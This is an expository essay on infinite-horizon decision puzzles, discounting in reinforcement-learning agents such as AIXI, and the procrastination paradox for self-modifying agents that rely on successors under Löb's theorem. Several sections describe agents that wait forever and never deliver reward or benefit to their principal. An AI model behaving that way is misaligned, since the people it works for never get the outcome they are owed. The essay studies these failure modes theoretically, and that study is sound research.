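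*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a puzzle called "Trumped" that involves neither chance nor an infinite prize. When a man named Donald arrives in purgatory, God offers him two days in heaven if he first spends a day in hell, after which he will return to purgatory for ever. A day in heaven is as good as a day in hell is bad, so Donald accepts. After that day in hell, God offers him two more days in heaven for one more day in hell, and the offer is repeated every day. If Donald stopped after 10 days, he would have 20 days in heaven to come, and after 100 days he would have 200. But he accepts every offer, so he spends eternity in hell, earning more and more days in heaven that he never uses. Donald is in a similar position to an agent whose principal lives in hardship while the fund grows.

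### From "one more year" to "never"

In the comments on Crooked Timber's *Gambling with the devil* (2003), which discusses the coin version, Jonathan Ichikawa set out the argument for always waiting another day, which implies that the player should never take the offer. He thought this was plainly absurd but could not see where the argument went wrong.

If the agent chooses a whole plan at once, the mistake is easy to find. The premise is that each delivery date is worse than the next one. "Never" is not the next date after any other, so the premise does not apply to it, and a direct comparison shows that it is worse than every delivery date.

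The inference is tempting because it works whenever there are finitely many options. Arntzenius and colleagues use the example of choosing an outfit. If a pair of green trousers goes better with every combination of your other clothes than any other pair does, then the best outfit includes the green trousers. There are finitely many outfits, so one must be the best, and any outfit without the green trousers could be improved by switching to them.

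They contrast this with a puzzle called "Satan's Apple". Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, which matters more to her than any amount of apple. She does better to take each single piece, whatever she does with the others, because one piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. But if she takes every piece, she loses the garden. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that, with infinitely many options, a rational person need not take each option that is better when considered separately.

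The mistake is harder to identify if the agent decides year by year. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that Donald evaluates each offer without asking which later offers he will accept. An agent with the single-payment fund can make the same mistake. If it correctly foresees that it will deliver at some later date, it should wait, because waiting brings the principal more. But if it foresees that it will always wait, it should deliver today, because waiting now brings the principal nothing. So an agent that waits for ever because it expects to deliver later is wrong about its own future every year.

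Correct foresight still does not give the agent a plan. Suppose it intends to deliver in year 50. In that year, it should deliver only if it would otherwise never deliver. But if it waits and then expects never to deliver after year 51, it should deliver in year 51. So in year 50 it can expect a larger delivery later, and it should wait. The same reasoning rules out any other date.

Eve's position is worse, because taking the next piece is better for her whatever she does later. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if Eve is certain her present choice has no influence on her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece and lose the garden. They make this surprising conclusion more plausible by replacing her with an endless series of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and wants only what is best for Eve. Adviser 37 cannot affect the others, so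 he should recommend taking piece 37, and every other adviser should do the same with theirs. If adviser 37 believes that the others think as he does, he could treat his refusal as evidence that they will refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning because his refusal would not cause theirs.

Arntzenius and colleagues also reject the response that each of Eve's choices is rational but the whole pattern is irrational. They argue that people only ever face particular decisions, so a rule about patterns would give Eve no reason to refuse any particular piece.

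### Binding, settling for enough, and doing without a best option

Arntzenius and colleagues think Eve needs to be able to bind herself. If she could irrevocably commit to taking only the first million pieces, she would stay in the garden. An ordinary resolution would not be enough, because after a million pieces she would again have a good reason to take one more. People usually value binding as a protection against temptation, as when Ulysses had himself tied to the mast before hearing the Sirens. Eve needs it even though her values never change and she never reasons badly.

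The commitment also has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with the observation that even a tiny independent chance of lapsing at each later piece would ruin Eve. Over infinitely many pieces, she would almost certainly lapse infinitely often. The single-payment fund is easier in this respect, because a commitment to deliver in year 50 has to hold only until then. Once the agent has delivered the money, it cannot take it back.

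An agent that binds itself to a delivery date loses flexibility. In the discussion with Fisher, Koopmans described a planner who gives up some immediate satisfaction to keep more options open, for example by building capital that suits many kinds of production. If the town floods in year 20, an agent committed to delivering in year 50 is less able to help. The agent also still has to choose a date, and for every date it could commit to, there is a better one.

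The agent could choose a date by settling for a result that is good enough. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life has an upper limit, they suggest, vaguely, picking a large number, which brings you very close to that limit. If the value grows without limit, even this advice fails, because there is no limit to get close to and any threshold for "good enough" is arbitrary.

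In the fund example, the delivery date depends heavily on the threshold. If a delivery of size F is worth F/(F + 100), the agent reaches 90% of the limit after about 45 years, 99% after about 94 and 99.9% after about 142. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99.9% therefore delays delivery by about 97 years. If value is simply the amount delivered, a target of 1,000 leads to delivery in year 48 and a target of 2,000 to delivery in year 62. The objective gives no reason to prefer either target, so the choice has to be based on something else, such as what the principal needs the money for. The agent also has to treat the target as final, because if it reconsiders in year 48, it will find that 5% more is available a year later.

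Arntzenius and colleagues themselves argue that when no option is best, one should stop asking what it is rational to do and simply rank the options. In the lifespan case, asking for two years is better than asking for one, and asking for three is better still. In the fund case, never delivering ranks last, so waiting forever is the worst choice. But delivering in year 1,000 ranks above delivering in year 50, so the ranking does nothing to make an agent deliver at a useful time.

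They also ask what would make someone pick one option over another, and answer with Buridan's ass, the animal in an old philosophical example that stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. A real ass would go to one of them rather than starve. The comparison is imperfect because the ass loses nothing by picking either bale, whereas an agent that picks year 50 knows year 51 would have been better. To deliver at all, the agent must be willing to choose an option it knows is worse than another.

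Rendall, in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, replies that Koopmans's paradox solves itself because a moral rule must apply to everyone in a similar position. If it is right for us to invest nearly everything, it is right for every later generation too, and the result is permanent poverty, which no plausible theory could require. This is a good reason to reject a rule of never delivering, but it doesn't help us choose among the other rules. In the constant-return fund, "every generation delivers 1%" and "every generation delivers 0.5%" both treat all generations alike, and when curvature is low the smaller share eventually gives the higher total.

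Rendall also doubts that investment keeps paying off for so long, and asks whether we would be much better off if the ancient Greeks or Romans had invested more. The arithmetic supports this doubt, since one unit earning 5% a year for two thousand years would grow to more than 10⁴² units, far more than any economy could produce. If returns eventually stop, waiting eventually stops being worthwhile, though that may take a very long time.

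### Comparing running totals

Economists have looked for a better objective instead. In 1965 Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed the overtaking criterion, which compares plans by their running totals. One plan overtakes another if its running total is always higher from some date on. A plan is best by this criterion if it overtakes every other plan.

The criterion can rank many plans that can't be compared by their totals because those totals are infinite. For example, a plan that delivers 2 a year for ever overtakes one that delivers 1 a year for ever. In Koopmans's model with years counted equally, the criterion picks the same best plan as adding up shortfalls from the golden rule.

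Some pairs of plans remain unranked. Suppose plan A delivers one unit in every odd year and plan B one in every even year. A is ahead after each odd year and level after each even year, so neither plan overtakes the other. Shiell notes that this gap is less serious when all years count equally, because Koopmans showed that any plan that can't be ranked is then infinitely worse than every plan that can.

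The criterion does not remove the incentive to wait. In the single-payment fund, delivery in year 10 gives a total of 163 from that year on, and delivery in year 11 gives a total of 171 from that year on. The later plan is ahead from year 11 on, so it overtakes the earlier one. Shiell proves the corresponding result for Koopmans's economy with people counted equally. He considers plans that build up capital beyond the golden rule, run it down in a splurge and then stay at the golden rule for ever. For any such plan, another whose splurge ends slightly later overtakes it.

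### A ban on falling consumption

Shiell's own solution is to allow only sustainable plans, which he defines as those in which consumption per head never falls. This rules out the splurge, which uses up capital and so forces consumption to fall afterwards. Among the remaining plans, one overtakes all the others. Under that plan, if the economy starts with too little capital, consumption rises steadily to the golden rule level and stays there. People save only for the lasting increase in output, because nobody may ever spend the capital itself.

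Shiell thought it unsatisfactory to attach a ban to an objective that favours what the ban forbids, so he also changed the objective. The new objective is to minimize the total distance between each person's utility and the golden-rule level, counting every person equally. Utility above that level counts against a plan just as utility below it does. He presents this as a contract between generations, in which early generations give up some consumption to build capital and later generations agree to take no more than the golden rule allows.

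The objective can therefore rank one plan above another that is better for everybody. Suppose that consumption per head at the golden rule is 10. Consumption alternates between 9 and 11 on the first plan, and between 8.9 and 10 on the second, because people throw the difference away. Everyone is better off on the first plan, but the second can score higher because nobody exceeds 10. Shiell accepts this as part of the contract. He is more troubled that the objective depends on technology, since the golden-rule level depends on what the economy can produce. A new invention would change what counts as taking too much, although one might expect an ethical principle to hold whatever people can produce.

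The solution can also require early generations to save a great deal. To limit this, Shiell adds a parameter that gives more weight to people who are further below the golden rule. The higher this parameter is, the more the first generations consume and the longer the economy takes to reach the golden rule. At the extreme, the first generation saves only enough to keep capital per head constant, and consumption never grows.

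Shiell's ban works because diminishing returns limit the consumption an economy can sustain, and it does not carry over to the growing fund. If the agent can make only one payment, delivery falls to zero afterwards, so the only plan the ban allows is never to deliver. If the agent can deliver every year, deliveries rise forever whether it delivers 2%, 1% or 0.5% of the fund each year. The ban permits all of these plans, and when curvature is low, each smaller share still overtakes the larger one.

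## Reward-maximizing agents with infinite or moving horizons

Shiell and the other economists were looking for an objective for a whole society to follow. Computer scientists face a similar choice when they write the objective of a program that learns by reinforcement. In each of a series of steps, or cycles, the program takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The program tries to collect as much reward as it can. If the reward measures what the principal receives, a program that never earns any reward never delivers any benefit to the principal.

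*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, a theoretical agent for unknown environments. It weighs every computable explanation of what it has observed and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an objective leads to when computing power is unlimited. Hutter considered the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the design. He found that letting the agent count rewards forever can fail badly, though it seems a natural choice when nobody knows how long the agent will run.

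### "Immortal agents are lazy"

In Hutter's example, an agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday. Three days of work earn 9 days of holiday, and 10 days earn 100. The agent gets one unit of reward for each day of holiday and nothing for work.

Suppose the agent lives for 110 cycles. Its best plan is to work for the first 10 and take the other 100 off, for a total reward of 100. In general, it should work for s cycles and then take s² cycles off, where s + s² is its lifetime. Splitting the work into shorter stretches earns less, because the time off grows with the square of the time worked. If the agent alternates between 2 cycles of work and 4 cycles off, it earns only 72.

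| Lifetime in cycles | Cycles of work before the first reward | Total reward | Share of life with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

Hutter defines an agent with an infinite horizon as one that chooses, in each cycle, an action that is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes. After 999 cycles of work, another cycle of work is still best for every lifetime of 1,001,000 cycles or more, so the agent works in cycle 1,000 too. The same holds in every later cycle, so the agent works forever and its total reward is zero, "obviously the worst possible behavior". AIXI does not know the rule at the start, but Hutter expects it to discover the rule by trial and error and then work forever too.

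A fixed but very distant horizon does not help much. Hutter wondered whether the exact horizon might hardly matter as long as it is large and simple to describe, such as 2^(2^16) cycles. In this environment, an agent with that lifetime would work for about 2^32,768 cycles, a number with nearly 10,000 digits, before its first holiday. He suspected but did not prove that the problem is limited to environments like this one, where actions affect rewards extremely far in the future. An investment that keeps growing also affects rewards that far ahead.

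An immortal agent could work for 1 cycle and take 1 off, work for 2 and take 4 off, work for 3 and take 9 off, and so on. It would get its first reward in cycle 2, and the share of cycles with reward would approach 100%. The agent misses this plan because it copies the opening actions of ever longer finite plans, which all begin with work.

In Hutter's single-reward example from 2006, an agent that collects in cycle k receives a reward of (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 in cycle 2, 0.9 in cycle 10 and 0.99 in cycle 100. As with the growing fund, an immortal agent has no best time to collect and may wait forever.

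### Average reward and discounted reward

An endless life can bring infinite total reward, so researchers often use the average reward per cycle instead. But Hutter points out that rewards in any finite opening period don't affect this average. An agent can waste its first million cycles, then switch to a good plan, and have the same average as if it had followed that plan from the start. In the holiday example, the plan with growing holidays has a far higher average than working for ever, but the agent never has a reason to start now. In the single-reward example, the average is zero whether the agent collects in cycle 2, in cycle 1,000 or never.

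The usual alternative is geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward by a fixed factor γ for each cycle of delay. The agent in the single-reward example then has a best cycle in which to collect, because it gains by waiting beyond cycle k only while k² is less than 1/(1 − γ). It collects in cycle 4 if γ is 0.9, in cycle 10 if γ is 0.99 and in cycle 100 if γ is 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, the best cycle gets later without limit, and Hutter warns that this leads to the same problems as an ever longer lifetime.

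His main result in 2006 relates average reward to discounted value, where the discounted value from cycle k is a weighted average of the rewards from that cycle onwards. If the discounted value converges as k grows, and the average reward also converges, the two limits are equal. This holds for any stream of rewards between 0 and 1, and for any discount weights that never rise and have a finite sum.

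Either one may fail to settle, however. Suppose the agent gets a reward for 1 cycle, none for 2, a reward for 3, none for 4 and so on. The average reward settles at 1/2, but the geometrically discounted value keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the stretches eventually become much longer than the period the agent cares about.

The theorem compares two ways of scoring the same stream of rewards in the distant future, so it does not imply that agents with the two objectives choose the same actions. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, gives an example with infinitely many states in which one policy maximizes discounted reward for every discount factor close enough to 1 but does not maximize the long-run average.

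### A horizon that moves with the agent

Many programs, such as those that play chess, avoid infinite sums by looking only a fixed number of steps ahead. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that does this and never collects any reward. It counts only the present step and the next. At each step it can move right, which earns nothing, or move up and collect the only reward it will ever get, which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. At step 1 the agent prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it moves right. At step 2 it prefers 3/4 at the next step to 2/3 now, so it moves right again, and the same happens at every later step.

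Looking further ahead doesn't fix this. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead plans at step 1 to collect at step 100, and at step 2 it plans to collect at step 101. An agent that considers only the present step takes the reward of 1/2 immediately, so it does better in this environment than either of the others.

A geometrically discounting agent with γ = 0.9 also collects. Discounted to step 1, the rewards at the first four steps are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so the agent plans to collect at step 3. At step 3, collecting is worth 0.75 and waiting another step is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it collects as planned.

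Lattimore and Hutter add that serious failures of this kind seem rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few strategic games offer a reward that keeps improving the longer the player delays taking it. An agent managing a growing fund does face such a reward.

### The condition for time consistency

Lattimore and Hutter also worked out which objectives avoid these changes of mind. At each step k, the agent gives a weight to the reward of every later step. It is time consistent in all environments if and only if these weights are always proportional to the ones it gave the same steps at step 1, so the relative weight of any two future steps never changes.

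The two-step agent fails this test. At step 1 it gives step 2 a weight of 1 and step 3 a weight of 0, but at step 2 it gives both a weight of 1. An agent with geometric discounting at 0.9 passes, because it counts step 3 90% as much as step 2 from the beginning. An agent with a fixed last date also passes, because it gives equal weight to every step up to that date and none to later steps.

The condition is necessary because, if the ratio between the weights of two steps changes, the agent will rank some pair of rewards at those steps differently at different times. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + κ × delay), produces reversals like those of the procrastinators. If κ is 1 and delay is in days, the agent prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (about 3.4 against 3.2 after weighting), but prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow (100 against 55). The economist Robert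 Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent kind if the weights depend only on the delay.

Time consistency does not guarantee delivery. An agent that gives every step a weight of 1 forever is time-consistent, but it has no best plan in the environment above. To guarantee that a best plan exists, Lattimore and Hutter also assume that rewards far enough in the future make almost no difference, which is the continuity condition again.

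Slight inconsistency does little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent's loss, judged by its original weights, is limited by how much the weights change over the steps that matter. Rounding errors in a geometric discount therefore cause very little loss, and so does ignoring everything beyond a sufficiently distant step. This limit is too loose to help the two-step agent, because its weights change by a full unit at every step, which is more than any available reward.

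### An agent that foresees its own changes of mind

An agent that knows its weights will change can take this into account. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and stop, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and stop, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3.

| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value at step 1 (weights 2, 1, 2) | Value of what remains at step 2 (weights 3, 1) |
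|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The last plan looks best at step 1, but the agent would abandon it at step 2 and take the 3. Continuing is therefore actually worth 5, and an agent that foresees this takes the 4 immediately.

Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, with its own weights. They look for a policy that no player would gain by abandoning if all the others follow it. Game theorists call such a policy a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists under their conditions.

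The two-step agent has exactly two such policies. Under the first, it would collect at any odd-numbered step. At step 1, waiting offers no reward within its horizon, because it would not collect at step 2 and cannot see as far as step 3, so it collects 1/2. Under the second, it would collect at any even-numbered step, so it waits once and collects 2/3. By the same reasoning, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead would collect within its first 100 steps.

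Correct foresight therefore solves the problem for an agent with a moving horizon, although it did not help the agent with the single-payment fund. The fund agent counts every future date, so refusing today never pushes delivery too far away to matter. But the moving-horizon agent must know exactly what its weights will be at every later step, and it needs a way to choose between several equilibria. Lattimore and Hutter see the need to choose between equilibria as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

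### How far ahead a discounting agent looks

A discount sequence is summable if its weights add up to a finite number. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, while the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows past any limit. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) shows how the weight on a step can stand for the chance that the agent's task lasts at least that long. The sum of the weights is then the expected length of the task, so summable weights correspond to a task with a finite expected length, even if it has no fixed limit.

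According to the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an optimal policy exists in every environment if the weights are summable, rewards stay between fixed limits, and the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations. Summable weights alone don't guarantee an optimal policy if rewards can grow without limit. Suppose the agent with the 5% fund gives year k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). These weights are summable, but the weighted value of delivering falls only until year 40 and then rises without end, so there is still no best date to deliver.

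Hutter measures farsightedness by the effective horizon, the number of cycles it takes for the remaining weight to fall by half. Under geometric discounting, the horizon is the same at every age, for example 14 cycles when γ is 0.95. Under the quadratic weights 1/(k(k + 1)), it grows with the agent's age. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so in the sum of the weights from cycle k onwards, everything cancels except 1/k. This sum halves when k doubles, so the effective horizon at age k is k cycles.

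| Discounting | Effective horizon at age 10 | At age 100 | At age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Quadratic | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| None, but a fixed lifetime of 1,000 | 496 | 451 | 1 |

An agent with quadratic weights becomes more farsighted as it ages but stays time consistent, because each weight is tied to a particular date rather than a delay. Hutter finds this appealing because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance, and he remarks that people aged k years rarely plan more than about k years ahead. Any constant horizon is too short for some tasks. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

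An agent that grows more farsighted with age also takes longer to deliver. Suppose agents of different ages enter Lattimore and Hutter's environment with the rising reward. With quadratic weights, a newly started agent collects at the first step, one of age 1,000 at the 22nd step after it arrives, and one of age 1,000,000 at the 707th. A geometric agent with γ at 0.9 collects at the third step at any age. Growing farsightedness is therefore a drawback for a principal who wants early benefits, though all these waits are finite and the agent collects when it planned to.

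### Early simulations

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several discount functions in a small simulated environment. The agent could take a reward of 4 at any step, or earn nothing for several steps and receive 1,000 at the sixth. Over 200 cycles, always taking the small reward earns 792, and always going for the large one earns 33,000. The agent was given the rules, so any difference in its behaviour had to come from how it discounted and planned.

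With geometric discounting, the agent always took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less and always went for the large one when γ was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it switched between the two erratically. With power discounting, which weighted step t by t^−1.01, it took the small reward for about 100 steps, then mixed the two, and finally went only for the large one, earning 15,412 in total. With hyperbolic discounting and κ at 1.8, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then go for the large one. It never went for the large one, and Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating".

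These early results come from a toy environment and are weaker evidence about discounting than they may seem. The agent estimated its best plan by sampling possible futures up to 10 steps ahead. By the stated formula with κ at 1.8, a reward of 1,000 six steps away is worth about 85, while taking 4 at each of ten steps is worth about 9. An exact planner would therefore have gone for the large reward from the first step, and so would an exact planner with power discounting. The simulated agent also became farsighted when κ was above 1.8, although a higher κ should make an agent more short-sighted. The procrastination therefore probably came from the approximate planning or from the way the program applied the discount. The theoretical argument that a moving horizon can cause endless delay does not depend on these results.

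### Later work on horizons

Later researchers have tried to make other discount functions practical. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that uncertainty about the hazard rate has the same effect on an agent's values as a non-geometric discount. For example, suppose the agent thinks its chance of being shut down at each step is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. It gives the next step a weight of 0.895. Fifty steps ahead, each further step multiplies the weight by almost 0.99, because a task that lasts that long almost certainly has the low hazard rate.

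With a fully hyperbolic discount, this one-step factor approaches 1, and an agent with an endless future may then have no well-defined objective. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) avoids this by capping the factor below 1. If the weights are 1/(1 + t) and the cap is 0.95, the discount is hyperbolic for about 19 steps and geometric after that. The cap keeps the discounted total finite, but by Strotz's result, an agent that restarts the same discount function at each step is still time inconsistent.

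Researchers have also studied whether an agent that has to learn about its environment eventually does about as well as one that knows it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that no agent can meet a strict version of this standard, and that whether one can meet a weaker version depends on how future rewards are discounted. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that predicts its own future reward without building a model of its environment. They prove that, if the predictions it considers include the correct one, its expected reward eventually stays within a small margin of the best achievable.

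Such a guarantee rules out waiting forever in the environment with the rising reward, since an agent that never collects always gets much less than it could. But it sets no deadline for reaching the standard. Kim and Lee's proof also covers only discount weights that fall at least as fast as a geometric sequence, which keeps the effective horizon below a fixed limit. Quadratic weights fall more slowly, so the proof does not extend to agents that become more farsighted with age.

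## The procrastination paradox: trusting a successor to deliver

The agents described so far delay delivery because a later delivery would be larger. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a case in which agents gain nothing by waiting but still wait forever.

### The button

An endless series of agents faces a button, one agent at each step. Each agent can press the button or leave it to its successor, which may be its own later self. Every agent values the outcome at 1 if any of them ever presses the button, no matter when, and at 0 if none does.

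Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, spell out the reasoning that leads each agent to leave the button alone:

1. If the agent leaves the button, its successor will face the same choice and follow the same rule.
2. The successor will either press the button or leave it because it has proved that a later agent will press it.
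3. Whatever the successor proves is true.
4. So someone will press the button in either case, and the agent can leave it.

Every agent in the series can reason like this, so none presses the button and the outcome is worth 0. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who always plan to do a task later.

Unlike the growing fund, which had no best plan, this problem has infinitely many, because pressing the button at step 1, step 2 or step 1,000 earns the full payoff of 1. The agents' values also stay the same over time, unlike those of agents with a moving horizon. The agents fail because each is wrongly certain that a later one will press the button.

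The argument works only if the goal has no deadline. If the goal were for someone to press the button by step 100, the agent at step 100 could not leave it to a successor. The argument also depends on the trust in line 3. Without that trust, an agent would know only that its successor had some argument for waiting, and it would have to press the button itself to be sure the button was pressed.

The reasoning shows only that leaving the button unpressed is no worse than pressing it, so a rule that breaks ties in favour of pressing would solve the problem as stated. But if pressing takes a little effort, or if the benefit grows a little with each step, waiting appears better than pressing. Because the agent trusts its successors to press the button, it doesn't recognise that the waiting will never end.

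### Why designers want agents that trust their successors

An agent that can improve its own program has to judge new versions of itself that may be more capable. It cannot do this by working out every choice a new version will make, because if it could, it would already be as capable. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but they knew from its design that it would choose moves aimed at winning. Similarly, an agent must be able to trust a successor on general grounds, without predicting what it will do. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

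Fallenstein and Soares study an agent that uses proofs to decide how to act. The agent has a safe default action. A separate component, which the agent does not fully trust, suggests alternatives and must supply a proof that each is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is correct. Otherwise it takes the default, which in the button problem is to press the button.

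The component might suggest building a successor of the same design. The natural argument for doing so is that the successor will depart from its own default only when it has proved that the alternative is at least as good, so if its proofs are reliable, it will do at least as well as its default. The designers would use this argument to justify the original agent. But for the agent to use it, the agent has to prove that its successor's proofs are reliable, and a theorem of logic obstructs that proof.

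### Löb's theorem

A proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound. Suppose a system has the axioms "someone presses the button at some step", "nobody presses it at step 1", "nobody presses it at step 2" and so on for every step. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, which can all be true together if someone presses the button at a later step. The system is therefore consistent, but it is unsound because its axioms can't all be true.

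Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 extends this. Suppose a system proves, for some statement S, "if this system proves S, then S is true". Löb showed that the system must then prove S.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result. Adding "S is false" to the system as a new axiom gives an enlarged system that can prove the original system does not prove S, since otherwise S would be true. But if the original system does not prove S, adding "S is false" creates no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This contradiction means that the original system proves S.

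A proof system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" only if it already proves S. If it could prove this for every statement, it would prove everything, including 0 = 1. An agent that uses the same proof system as its successor therefore can't trust everything the successor proves.

Fallenstein and Soares consider what happens if the agent and its successors all use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent cannot establish line 3 of the button argument, so it presses the button by default. They describe this obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". The same obstacle prevents the agent from approving even an obviously harmless change to its own program. Designers would like an agent that trusts its successors enough to build them, but not so much that it leaves pressing the button to them.

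### Marcello's Waterfall

One way around Löb's theorem is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on up to T₇. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, such an agent can rewrite itself only seven times. This limit is useful in the button problem, because an agent that uses T₀ has no weaker system to give a successor and must press the button itself, by the eighth step at the latest.

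Marcello's Waterfall, named after Herreshoff, is an endless chain of this kind in which each system proves that the next is sound. It relies on a property that every whole number has, such as not encoding a proof that ZFC contradicts itself. A system can confirm the property for any particular number but cannot prove it for all numbers. System number n has the axiom that if n has the property, whatever the next system proves is true. Since system n can confirm that n has the property, it can prove that the next system is sound.

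Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the systems in this chain are consistent but unsound. They prove that the property fails for some number, but they never identify one. The chain of trust would break at that number, and the agent there would have to press the button. The agents are therefore relying on an agent that does not exist, as in the list of axioms about the button.

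*Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a workshop at Yudkowsky's institute, describes an agent that is willing to put off its goal because it believes its future self will achieve it. The agent reasons the same way at every later step. If every proof system in the chain were sound, this endless delay could not happen, because an agent could not prove that the goal will be achieved when it never will be.

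### Weaker forms of trust

The Consistency Waterfall avoids the paradox by requiring less trust in the successor. Fallenstein's note, which describes joint work with Paul Christiano, constructs an endless chain of sound systems in which each proves only that the next is consistent. This is enough for some goals. Suppose the successor's system proves that a reactor never overheats. If the reactor did overheat at step 500, the system could also prove that by a finite calculation, assuming that a computer can simulate the reactor. The system would then be inconsistent. Since it is consistent, the reactor never overheats.

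The same argument fails for the claim "someone presses the button at some step". If nobody ever presses it, no finite calculation can show this, because someone might still press it later. Knowing that the successor's system is consistent therefore gives the agent no reason to believe a proof that someone will press the button. The agent presses it itself.

An agent of this kind needs a goal that finite evidence could refute, such as pressing the button by step 100. Fallenstein and Soares show that discounted rewards also work if the discount weights have a finite sum. The agent must prove that a new plan earns at least as much in total as its default plan. If the new plan earned less, a long enough calculation would show this, because the rewards still to come would eventually be too small to close the gap. The agent can therefore trust its successors' proofs about such totals and approve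 an endless series of rewrites.

Designers cannot simply keep strengthening the trust in such a chain. A known theorem concerns 2-consistency, a property stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness. It shows that no computer program can list an endless series of sufficiently strong 2-consistent systems in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) builds on this theorem to study which more complicated series are possible, and finds that the answer also depends on how the series is presented.

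Fallenstein devised parametric polymorphism, which lets all the agents use the same proof system. The goal contains an unspecified number κ, as in "the world stays safe for at least κ steps". After one step only κ − 1 steps remain, so the successor's task is slightly smaller than the agent's. The agent trusts its successor's proofs about the smaller task. Löb's theorem allows this because the agent does not assume that its own proofs about its current task are correct. An agent that had to prove that someone presses the button within κ steps would have to allow for κ being 1, so it would press the button immediately.

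In the comments on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, Nate Soares explains that these agents think their successors might become inconsistent after κ steps, but accept this because their goal does not extend beyond that point. A designer therefore has to divide a goal into conditions on individual steps, which is difficult for a goal such as "do this eventually".

*Vingean Reflection* accepts that both constructions solve the button problem but finds other faults in them. Agents in a waterfall trust their successors but not exact copies of themselves, so they want to rewrite themselves whenever they examine their own code. An agent with parametric polymorphism trusts copies of itself about later decisions, but not about the decision it faces now. If it sees a copy solve the same hard problem, it can't save time by copying the answer. Most of these agents also can't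 rely on their own notes. If one proves a difficult statement, writes it in a notebook and finds it there a week later, it knows that it proved the statement but can't conclude that the statement is true.

A reader's comment on the summary warns against giving agents everything they lack here. Suppose an agent trusts that it only takes safe actions, and a perfect predictor tells it which action it is about to take. The agent concludes that the action is safe and takes it, whatever the action is. The commenter wants some particular version of the agent to have checked every decision. The button argument does not meet this requirement, because each agent relies on the next one to check.

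### Certainty that nobody justifies

The paradox does not depend on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that it appears in almost the same form in a system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead. A short version of the paradox uses a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program also consults the oracle.

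Let pᵢ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent i or some later agent presses the button. Agent i must press if pᵢ₊₁ is below 1. If pᵢ₊₁ is 1, pressing gains nothing, so the agent may press or not. The oracle's answers must be consistent with these rules.

Suppose pᵢ is below 1 for some agent i. Then pᵢ₊₁ is also below 1, because it covers fewer chances to press. Agent i must therefore press, which makes pᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. So the probability is 1 for every agent, and the rules then do not require anyone to press.

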